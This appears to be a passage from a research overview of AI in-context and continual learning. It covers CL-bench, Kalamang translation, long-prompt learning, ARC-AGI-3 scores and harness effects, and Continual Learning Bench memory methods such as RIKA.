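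The assumption of independence is unrealistic, though. A model that misreads the central rule of a game will fail every rubric that depends on it, while a model that understands the game will probably meet most of them. Successes and failures therefore cluster within tasks, which raises the share of perfect answers for a given share of rubrics met. Models can thus answer 17% of tasks perfectly while meeting far fewer than 90% of the rubrics. Tasks also differ in their number of rubrics, which goes up to 114, and those with fewer are easier to complete.

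The results from May 2026 show how large this effect can be. According to Wizwand, the basic GPT-5-mini system met 54.5% of rubrics. If the rubrics were independent, it would have solved about one task in 24,000, but it solved 14%. If the 54.5% is an average over tasks, its failed answers met about 47% of their rubrics. The figure for the version with PEEK is about 51%. So these systems learned a good deal that earned them no credit, but their typical failed answer met only about half of its rubrics.

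The solving rate can also change when the amount learned does not. Another of the six systems, which used compaction, met 54.6% of rubrics, almost the same share as the basic version, but solved 20% of tasks instead of 14%. The sample was perhaps 50 tasks, so that difference may be due to chance.

Whether a partly correct answer is useful depends on what it is for. A physicist who wanted the electron's angle could use GPT-5.2's answer and add the units herself. A drone operator can't use a flight plan that leaves out the airspace request, and the plan is more dangerous if software carries it out before anyone reads it. For an agent that acts unsupervised, the strict score is the better guide, as long as the rubrics cover things that matter. The share of rubrics met is more informative for a model that drafts work for a person to check. Both scores count a missing safety step the same as a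 missing unit. Distinguishing these errors would require someone to mark which rubrics are essential.

Grading adds some uncertainty to the scores. GPT-5.1 graded the answers and was told to fail any that missed a requirement. Dou and colleagues compared it with two other models as judges and found more than 90% agreement, which they take as evidence that GPT-5.1 wasn't favouring its own answers. If they counted agreement by task, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that rejected every answer would agree with GPT-5.1 on roughly 80% of tasks. People also checked 100 of its gradings and found more than 90% correct, but so few answers pass that even a few wrong gradings per hundred can noticeably change the score.

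CL-bench has no human scores to compare these results with. Dou and colleagues note that the experts who wrote the material can't be neutral test subjects and that people outside the field may lack the background to follow it. They suggest giving novices a fixed time to study each context. Until someone does this, CL-bench can rank models and track their progress, but it can't support the claim that models learn from documents worse than people do.

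### Learning a language from a grammar book

Grammar books for languages that hardly appear on the web offer a more natural test of learning from a document. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tested models on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The models received passages from a grammar book, entries from a word list, and Kalamang sentences paired with English translations, then translated new sentences in both directions. Their translations were promising but worse than those of a person who had learned from the same materials.

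In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues tested whether models apply the grammar they read in a prompt by separating the book's explanations from its example sentences. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences and their translations, and the explanations contributed very little. Grammatical information helped more with tasks about grammar itself, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed.

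A model can translate quite well by finding similar sentences and reusing their parts, so a good translation score doesn't prove that it can follow a stated rule. CL-bench is less open to this shortcut because, in the July analysis, the task or context explicitly stated 71.6% of the requirements and only 2.0% came from implicit examples. The Kalamang experiments used models now several generations old, and later models may make better use of the explanations.

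### Thousands of examples in one prompt

Recent models can take in thousands of worked examples in a prompt, as many as some entire training sets contain. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025) tested prompts of this size in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. Accuracy was still rising after thousands of examples on many datasets with a large number of possible labels, as when a company sorts customer messages into dozens of categories.

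They compared this with two alternatives. The first was to pick a few relevant examples for each question and put only those in the prompt. This worked very well with short prompts, but adding more examples helped less. The second was fine-tuning, which needed more data than in-context learning but could overtake it when there was enough. For a company with a few hundred labelled messages, the prompt is therefore a reasonable place to start, though very long prompts cost more to run.

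The order of the examples mattered less in long prompts than in short ones, although accuracy fell when all the examples with the same label were grouped together. Bertsch and colleagues also found that the gains did not depend on the model processing the examples jointly, which it would presumably need to do to build a general rule from the whole collection. A longer list seems more likely to help mainly by raising the chance that some example resembles the new case. If so, extra examples will help least with a case that resembles none of them.

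## Can agents work out an unfamiliar environment without instructions?

An agent facing an unfamiliar program, or the machine with two unmarked levers, has no manual or list of examples to learn from, so it has to gather evidence by trying things. A prominent test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small video games without instructions. The leading models scored below 1% at launch, and by September one had reached 99.9%. How much of that rise reflects better learning depends on how the test works and on the harness around each model.

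### Games nobody explains

In the foundation's earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Some competition entries briefly retrained a model during the test. The weights of the commercial models that ARC Prize tests on ARC-AGI-3 don't change during play.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Each game has several levels. The first is so easy that random play sometimes wins it, and later levels combine earlier mechanics with new ones, so a player who misunderstood level 2 is likely to struggle by level 5.

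The designers left words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. Players need only very basic ideas, for instance that objects persist, that one thing can be inside another, and that some objects pursue goals. To check that the games differed from each other, the designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

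A model gets each frame as text, along with a short prompt saying that it is playing a game and its goal is to win. The prompt doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 hidden games, called the semi-private set, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly have different mechanics.

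Ten members of the public tried each game once at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. It bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, so the statement doesn't mean that a typical person solves all of them. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

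### Scoring by actions

In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, the two best entries tried as many actions as possible in the hope of hitting a winning combination. ARC Prize wanted to reward understanding instead, so the score for a completed level depends on how many actions it took:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by number of actions and uses the middle person's count (the third-best of four or five, for instance). The cap of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut in one level from dominating the result.

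If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that also takes 10 scores 100%. With 20 actions it scores (10/20)² = 25%, and with 40 it scores about 6%. With 100 it would score 1%, but on the official leaderboard ARC Prize stops the agent at five times the human median, here about 50 actions, and counts the level as unfinished.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. An agent that finishes only the first three levels can't score more than 6/15, or 40%, however quickly it plays them.

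An agent that wins every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores only 25%, so an agent can understand the games fairly well and still get a middling score. But an agent that scores 0.5% can't have understood much. It would get that score by playing the first level at the human baseline in one five-level game out of 13 and failing every other level.

The formula counts only actions in the game, so an agent can reason at any length between moves without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience the agent needed, but not how much computation it used.

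### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize now tests models in two harnesses. The standard harness is a minimal interface shared by every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts the context when it gets long.

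The scores in this table come from the hidden games:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
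| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The last three scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. The same page lists GPT-6 at its adapter score, so the newer scores may well come from the adapter too and are not safe to compare with those from July. The Opus 5 score may also understate what the model can do, because there was time to test it at only one reasoning setting (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

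Many other models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, listed on 5 November, scores 2.55%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from late September, scores 72.44%. The two models score the same on ARC-AGI-1 (96.5%) and nearly the same on ARC-AGI-2 (81.7% for Inkling and 83.9% for Sonnet). A difference in harness might account for part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap, though probably not most of it. Working out a rule from examples someone else has chosen seems to be a different skill from learning the rules of a game by playing it.

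### How earlier models misread the games

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both released between March and July, scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from the public games to explain the low scores, and identifies three recurring kinds of failure.

The most common failure was to identify correctly what an action did without working out its purpose. In a game code-named cd82, the player reproduces a target pattern by turning a container and then dipping it in paint. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

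Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combinations of keys, for Breakout, an arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. Because the two looked similar on the screen, it inferred that the whole game worked like Breakout and used its actions to test that theory. It too scored zero. The Bayesian account of in-context learning predicts this sort of error.

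The third failure was winning a level without learning the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported the active character. The level could be won despite this mistake, and the win made things worse because Opus treated it as confirmation. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus instead tried to fill each target by clicking it, never recovered, and scored 2.04% on the game.

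Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was false, while GPT-5.5 tended to consider more possibilities but often failed to commit to one. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept going back to ideas from Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. A model that commits too early needs something to make it check its theory, but more checking would probably make things worse for a model that never commits.

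These diagnoses are less certain than the scores. Coding agents first compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that produced more explanation. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how it makes its choices.

### Why the harness matters so much

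In July, OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so poorly on simple games. When they looked at its attempts, they found two problems with the harness.

Sol does most of its thinking in private text that it writes before each visible reply, and the harness discarded that text after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only 42 frames would fit. The sixth level of the public game vc33 takes people about 50 actions, so a model playing it as well as a person would have lost the level's opening moves before finishing.

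OpenAI ran Sol again, this time keeping its past reasoning and compacting earlier context instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and it tested on the public games, which are easier. But the changes gave Sol no information about any game, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in its products.

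According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores avoid company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It was still disputed whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already present in Claude's. If it had, differences between the models don't fully explain the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting both conditions. These are the scores for GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

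| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. One interpretation is that Astra could learn the games all along, but the standard harness hid this ability. That harness discarded Astra's reasoning after each move, whereas human testers could remember why they had made theirs. Astra's developer also presumably trained it to work with access to its earlier reasoning.

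This reading could explain why Astra did worse with reasoning effort set to low than with it set to none, although ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation. At the none setting, any thinking Astra does has to go into its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking moves into hidden text, which the harness discards.

Alternatively, the adapter may supply part of the ability that the scores measure. Deciding what to remember is a large part of learning a new game, and the standard harness leaves that to the model. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions. In the adapter, engineers have already arranged to keep the model's reasoning and to condense the history into a summary at the right time. If a model with its effort set to none has no hidden reasoning to preserve, its rise from 35.2% to 96.7%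 probably comes mostly from better handling of the history.

The adapter can't account for most of the ability, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in July and scored 38.3% on easier games. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games and Astra scored 62.7%, so the newer model is much better with or without the help.

The adapter score is the more relevant of the two to whether a system can adapt without retraining, because the weights are fixed in both conditions and the adapter is closer to how people use the model. But a company whose own agent drops old messages from the context shouldn't expect the same performance.

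Some harnesses provide much more than memory. ARC Prize's replay harness gets 100% on the public games by repeating what people did. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another. A harness tuned on particular games can contain human solutions to them, so ARC Prize keeps such systems off its official leaderboard.

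Even general advice can improve an agent's performance. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) used the same agent for ARC-AGI-3, mazes and command-line tasks. He then changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. When it did, a simple program restarted it with a reminder of its goal. This raised the ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

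The agent still did worse than one that Rodionov had built for ARC-AGI-3. When he had the program reset the game after a loss, instead of leaving that to the agent, the gap shrank by roughly 34% to 60%. The agent already had the instructions for resetting, so the change gave it no new information. An agent can evidently have the information it needs and still not use it reliably. The better scores also took more computation, and Rodionov's experiments don't separate the effect of extra thinking from that of better organisation.

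### How Astra plays

Astra's notes are much denser than those of earlier models, with the objects, the rules and the next few moves in a line or two. ARC Prize found that Astra had made up a shorthand during play. In a game with extendable parts, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to the parts coloured 8 and 10. Other notes recorded which screen coordinates operated which part, or where the player stood, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything. GPT-5.5 had trouble forming a usable theory from what it saw, and Opus 4.7 tended to form the wrong one.

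People can also use these notes to see the model's assumptions about the game. The adapter makes this harder in one respect, because it carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't see.

When Astra can run code, it also builds its own tools. In another harness, PRO-LONG, it played tu93, a maze with guards and patrols. It first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize doesn't treat the comparison with them as like-for-like.

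In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, so it is a higher bar than a median of everyone who tried. ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people when they understand a game's mechanics, but waste moves when they don't. It had expected people to remain more efficient even once AI could finish the games.

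Astra outperforms humans this clearly only in the number of actions it takes. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Writing the rules down as a program

Some researchers have built agents that turn their theory of a game into a program, which predicts the next frame from the current one and an action. The agent can check the program against everything it has seen, then try out plans in it without using real moves. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public games from 1.5% to 78.4% this way. Removing the part that tracks which effects are still uncertain lowered the score by about 20 points. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) reached 100% on the same games with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In its tests with Opus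 4.8, repairing the program automatically after every failed prediction made it much more accurate but gave a score of 83.1%, while letting the agent decide when to ask for a better program gave 88.5%. A program can predict the result of every move correctly and still be wrong about the goal. All these scores come from public games, so they are weaker evidence than Astra's of how agents handle unfamiliar games.

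### What a nearly perfect score establishes

Astra's result is strong evidence that it was not just retrieving games from memory. ARC Prize made the hidden games by hand, kept them off the web and gave them mostly different mechanics from the public ones. A model that could only retrieve games from memory would have done what GPT-5.5 did in ls20. Testing a commercial model means sending the games through its developer's servers, which creates a small risk of leaks, but only a very large leak would produce Astra's 99.9%.

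The format, however, was public. ARC Prize released three preview games in July 2025 and 25 public ones in March 2026. A developer could write or generate thousands of similar games and train on them, and ARC Prize lists this among the kinds of overfitting it wants to discount. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had probably seen a good deal of ARC material in training when it was tested on the earlier puzzles. Given a puzzle made up only of numbers, it correctly called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", although its prompt contained neither the colours nor the name of the benchmark.

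Outsiders can't check whether something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3, because the leading developers don't publish their training data. The Decoder noted that Anthropic hadn't explained the jump in Opus 5's score, and said targeted data and reinforcement learning were plausible factors. Any model that improves this fast on one benchmark raises the same suspicion.

A model trained on lookalike games would still have to work out each hidden game while playing it. But its success would resemble DeepMind's AdA's success on new tasks of the kind AdA had practised. It would be weaker evidence that the model could learn unfamiliar accounting software by clicking around in it.

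Games released after a model's training data ends offer a separate check. OpenAI cites a demonstration by the academic Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game wasn't designed as an AI test. Still, it is a sequel, and the model probably knew a lot about the original. One successful run also doesn't establish a success rate. Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed too, but that is weaker evidence of adapting to something new, because players have been writing guides to it for two decades.

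ARC-AGI-3's games are also much more controlled than most workplaces. ARC Prize describes them as deterministic and closed-ended, and says that Astra's result doesn't prove general intelligence. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so an agent can learn what a key does from one careful trial. In an office, the same email may get a different response on Tuesday than on Monday, so an agent may need many trials to separate a rule from chance. Mistakes also matter less in the games, because a player can restart the level. And every game can be won, so a perfect score doesn't show how Astra behaves when a task is impossible.

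Efficient play also leaves some doubt about how the model learned. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, point out that a system may succeed because it revised a theory that the evidence contradicted, or because it kept producing candidates until one worked. Astra makes too few moves for blind trial and error in the game to explain its score, but it could be trying many candidates in its reasoning, where they wouldn't lower its score.

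Kim and Kim suggest changing the task and watching how behaviour changes. In a game like cd82, a tester could change the colours and layout but keep the mechanics. A model that has understood the game should then play much as before. The tester could also change what one key does, in which case the model should revise its belief about that key and keep the rest of its theory. ARC-AGI-3 does part of this, since new levels bring new mechanics, but each frame comes with the level number, so the model knows when to expect something new. An agent at work may not be told when a rule changes.

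## Do agents improve with experience, and do they notice when conditions change?

An agent with a job gets a long series of related tasks, and what it learns from the early ones could help with the later ones, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 can forget each game once it is over. Continual learning means improving through such a series and keeping the improvement. In June 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the company Snorkel AI published a test of this ability, Continual Learning Bench. According to an article by Snorkel AI (2026), the test is meant to show whether a model's first nine problems help it with the tenth.

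### Why a high score doesn't show learning

One of the benchmark's tasks is 120 hands of poker. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with every earlier hand in its context, won about 340 big blinds (a big blind is a standard opening bet, here 10 chips), the second-best result among twelve systems. But Sonnet still won about 317 big blinds when the harness cleared its context after every hand, so its result came mostly from poker skill it already had.

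A rising score can mislead too, since the later tasks may simply be easier. The developers therefore had each system do the same tasks with its history and also starting fresh each time, and measured its gain:

gain = (reward with history − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

Suppose an agent averages 0.55 with its history and 0.40 without it, and the maximum is 1. The history added 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so the gain is 25%. A negative gain means the agent would have done better without its history. Sonnet's gain at poker was only about 3%, because an expert who knew the opponents' strategies would have won about 1,139 big blinds.

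An agent can have a high gain and still do poor work. On a task about patient survival, a version of Sonnet that kept notes had the lowest reward of the twelve systems but the highest gain, because it did even worse without its notes. Anyone choosing an agent would need to know both its gain and its reward.

### Six sequences of tasks

The benchmark has 301 tasks in six sequences, and experts in each field checked that there was something to learn.

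| Sequence | Length | What an agent could carry forward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 19 issues in two Python projects | Where the main code is and how to run the tests |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
| Predicting patient survival | 20 datasets from five studies of a fictional disease | How patients' traits relate to survival |
| Querying a database | 40 questions | How the database is organised |
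| Poker | 120 hands against three kinds of opponent | Each opponent's fixed habits |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years, with one of three stores visible each year | Growth rates and the effect of prices |

In the database task, the agent answers questions about Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments. It gets no description of the database, whose columns have cryptic names such as "prc". The three product groups also follow different conventions. For example, electronics prices are in cents, while the others are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0.

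Question 8 asks how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that remembers that electronics is group 2 and that "vrf" marks a verified purchase can write the right query straight away, get 18,743, and score 14/15, or about 0.93. An agent starting fresh has to find the table and column first, and scores 0.80 if that takes two more queries.

The database changes after question 20, and the agent has to notice. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices but keeps the old one. In the instrument reviews, the date moves to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old timestamps disappear. The table of instrument attributes gets a new name and loses some rows, and a new table replaces it.

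Some of these changes are much easier to notice than others. A query that uses the attribute table's old name should return an error, which is a clue that something has changed. A query on the old price column still works and returns a plausible but outdated price, so an agent that confidently relies on its memory of this column may do worse than one that checks again.

This is concept drift, like the warehouse's unannounced swap of colours. The agent shouldn't discard everything it knows about the database, because much of it is still true. In poker, the opponent changes four times, and two of those changes bring back an earlier opponent, so the agent should keep its old lessons even when they don't apply to the current one. In the radio task, what the agent learned about a channel stays true after the channel falls silent, and silent channels still count in the scoring, so an agent that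 deletes them loses points.

No learner could reach the maximum in the formula, so it somewhat understates gains. A perfect database score requires answering all 40 questions without any queries, and the poker maximum is calculated as if the learner knew the opponents from the first hand. If every database question needs at least one query, Sonnet's gain on that task rises from 25% to about 28%.

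### What the agents gained

The simplest method in the test leaves the full history of earlier tasks in the context. A notepad harness instead carries over notes that the model writes for itself. Mem0 stores pieces of information from earlier tasks and retrieves those that seem relevant to the current one. ACE keeps a playbook of advice and revises it as it goes. The test also includes Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI.

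These are the results for the two models that they paired with several methods, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points and the average cost of a run through all six sequences:

| Model | Method | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
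| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% (no interval) | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Sonnet with its full history came first, but its interval overlaps with Claude Code's. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history in both gain and cost. ACE cost more than three times as much as the full history and gained less than half as much. More expensive models didn't reliably learn more either. With full histories, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash 16.4%.

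The official leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, now has somewhat different figures. Claude Code and Sonnet with its full history tie at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 reaches 22.4% and the full history 18.9%, and the notepad's gain has doubled to 15.6%. ACE is still low, at 7.7%. The weak result for notepads is therefore less certain than the weak result for ACE. Keeping the full history is among the better methods in both versions.

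The gains behind these averages differ widely between tasks. Based on the developers' totals, Sonnet with its full history gained 71% on furniture sales, 23% to 25% on the database, radio and bug-fixing tasks, 7% on patient survival and 3% on poker. Without the sales task, its average gain would be 16%.

The developers say the systems learned very little in bug fixing, patient survival and poker. That seems a little harsh for bug fixing, where Sonnet with its full history and GPT-5.4 with Mem0 both made clear gains, though four of the twelve systems did worse with their history than without it. In the survival task, the agents got no scores between datasets, so they could only check their ideas against later studies. Experts had confirmed that the underlying pattern was learnable, but no system found it. Spurious correlations apparently misled them all, since each study contains confounding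 variables that can make a trait look more closely tied to survival than it is.

Large gains didn't always reflect steady improvement. In the database task, the agent without a history often scored zero on a question, while the agent with a history usually scored above zero. Much of the gain came from avoiding these zeros.

### Using old lessons and absorbing new ones

The developers split the gain into two parts, stability and plasticity. Stability is the part from the first task after each change in conditions, when the agent has only older experience to use. Plasticity is the part from all the other tasks, when the agent already has some experience of the current conditions. An agent that quickly learned to beat each poker opponent, but had to start over when an earlier opponent returned, would have high plasticity and low stability.

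Sonnet with a notepad had the highest stability but was worse at absorbing new information (plasticity), where Claude Code and agents with full histories did best. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so most of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. But the stability figures are based on very few tasks. Poker has five stages, so only five of its 120 hands count towards stability, and at the first of those the agent has nothing to remember yet.

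The sales task's underlying growth rates are constant, but one agent overreacted to its latest feedback. After scoring 0.945 for a year's forecasts, it decided that it had overestimated New York. It then forecast flat sales of about 228 a year for a king-size bed frame, and its score slipped to 0.936. The next year, it decided that it had underestimated the bed frame and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

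Another agent ignored what it had learned. It had seen measures such as family history and cognitive scores in earlier studies. The fifteenth survival dataset lacked these measures, so the agent concluded that the 28 patient groups defined by them "don't apply here". It gave all 28 groups the same survival estimates and earned a reward of 0.005.

Outdated beliefs can hurt an agent more than forgetting does. At poker, Sonnet won about 115 big blinds with a notepad, some 200 fewer than with no memory. The developers report that memory systems often introduced false generalisations and stale beliefs. For example, the first poker opponent never folds, so a note not to bluff would be good advice for 20 hands but might lose chips against later opponents. An agent that kept a record of the hands could reread them and see which opponent the advice came from, but one with only the note is less likely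 to find the mistake.

### Failing to recover after a change

The total for the database task combines how well an agent learned the database with how well it handled the migration. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), released in October, measures the effect of a rule change more directly. Six models had learned enough to do better than chance before the change, and their accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 percentage points on the first batch of tasks after it. Over the last two batches, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

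Some initial drop is unavoidable because an agent can't know a new rule before seeing its effects. The incomplete recovery is the more serious problem. The weaker models' scores in the test fell only slightly, because those models had learned little before the change, so an agent whose score holds steady hasn't necessarily adapted.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), also from October, suggests one reason for slow recovery. When people played its games repeatedly, they tried more varied strategies, while agents more often reused what had worked before. Reusing a good strategy works while nothing changes, but an agent that rarely tries anything else gets little evidence that a better one has become available. New layouts or characters could also slow the agents' learning, even when the rules stayed the same.

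### Waiting before trusting a lesson

Agents could avoid some of these problems by storing lessons more selectively. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, measured how many stored lessons hurt performance. They took the memories that four systems had built up on three of the benchmark's sequences and split them into single claims. They removed one claim at a time and compared the agent's performance on later tasks with and without it, five times each. They counted a claim as harmful if the 95% confidence interval for its effect was entirely below zero.

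Between 12% and 33% of the claims were harmful. If a claim had no effect, chance alone would put it in this category about 2.5% of the time, so chance can't explain most of them. Mem0 had the fewest, at 12% to 13%. Some harmful claims relied on information that wasn't available later, some didn't fit the later tasks, and others had become outdated. (Stored memories can also spread harmful behaviour, which is a separate problem.)

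Huang and Ma's own system, RIKA, treats observations and generalisations differently. If feedback from the environment directly confirms a claim, such as which column holds order amounts, RIKA adds it to the agent's context for the next batch of tasks. It adds a generalisation, such as a rule that pending orders never count as revenue, only once the pieces of evidence for it outnumber those against it by three. Later evidence can also count against an accepted claim, which lets the agent drop lessons that a change in conditions has made false. RIKA removes a claim from the context if it falls below its threshold, and deletes it if it stays below the threshold for three batches.

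On all six sequences of Continual Learning Bench, RIKA had a higher average gain than the full history with each of four models:

| Model | Full history | RIKA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.6% | 23.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 14.7% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | 20.1% |

This result changes part of the finding from June, because a carefully designed memory can beat keeping everything. It doesn't show that agents now learn much more in total. RIKA's gains are still below the 25.4% gain for Sonnet with its full history, although Huang and Ma didn't test RIKA with Sonnet. RIKA also doesn't help in every case. In the radio task, DeepSeek's reward rose by 0.30 with its full history but by less than 0.02 with RIKA. At poker, Gemini 3 Flash did worse with every memory method than with none.

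Most of RIKA's advantage seems to come from being selective about which claims it accepts. When Huang and Ma had it accept every claim immediately, DeepSeek's database score fell from 0.281 to 0.225, below the 0.256 it got with its full history. This version also scored slightly lower than the full history on the other two sequences they tried. This fits a result from *Learn2Play Bench*, where the model Kimi K3 did better with full histories than with methods that first distilled them into rules. Agents tend to write down rules on too little evidence, though writing them down isn't necessarily a mistake.

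### When the history no longer fits

Keeping everything works partly because the benchmark's sequences are short, from 12 to 120 tasks. An agent that worked for a year would probably fill any current context window, and some of its history would have to be dropped. Harnesses usually handle this with automatic compaction, but several groups now let the model decide what to keep.

In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) put a model's context in a file that the model can edit with ordinary commands. After an edit, the model reads the file's new contents as its context. One model kept a scoreboard of its helper agents this way, updating it 163 times while its context stayed at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. On software optimisation tasks lasting up to 12 hours, with a context limit of 32,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.0 with an editable context and 42.3 with automatic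 summaries.

Newer models vary a lot in how well they use such control. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) gave four of them a command for replacing parts of their history with a summary, while the originals stayed in an archive. On 90 questions about US government finances, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% correctly when it managed its own context and 21% when the harness did. Claude Opus 5.5 used the command in only 4% of tasks. When warned that space was running out, it usually handed in an answer instead of making room.

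The advantage shrank as the context limit grew, and having control sometimes lowered scores. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro made their first cuts much earlier than necessary when they weren't told to wait until the context was nearly full. They then scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction at limits of 128,000 tokens and above.

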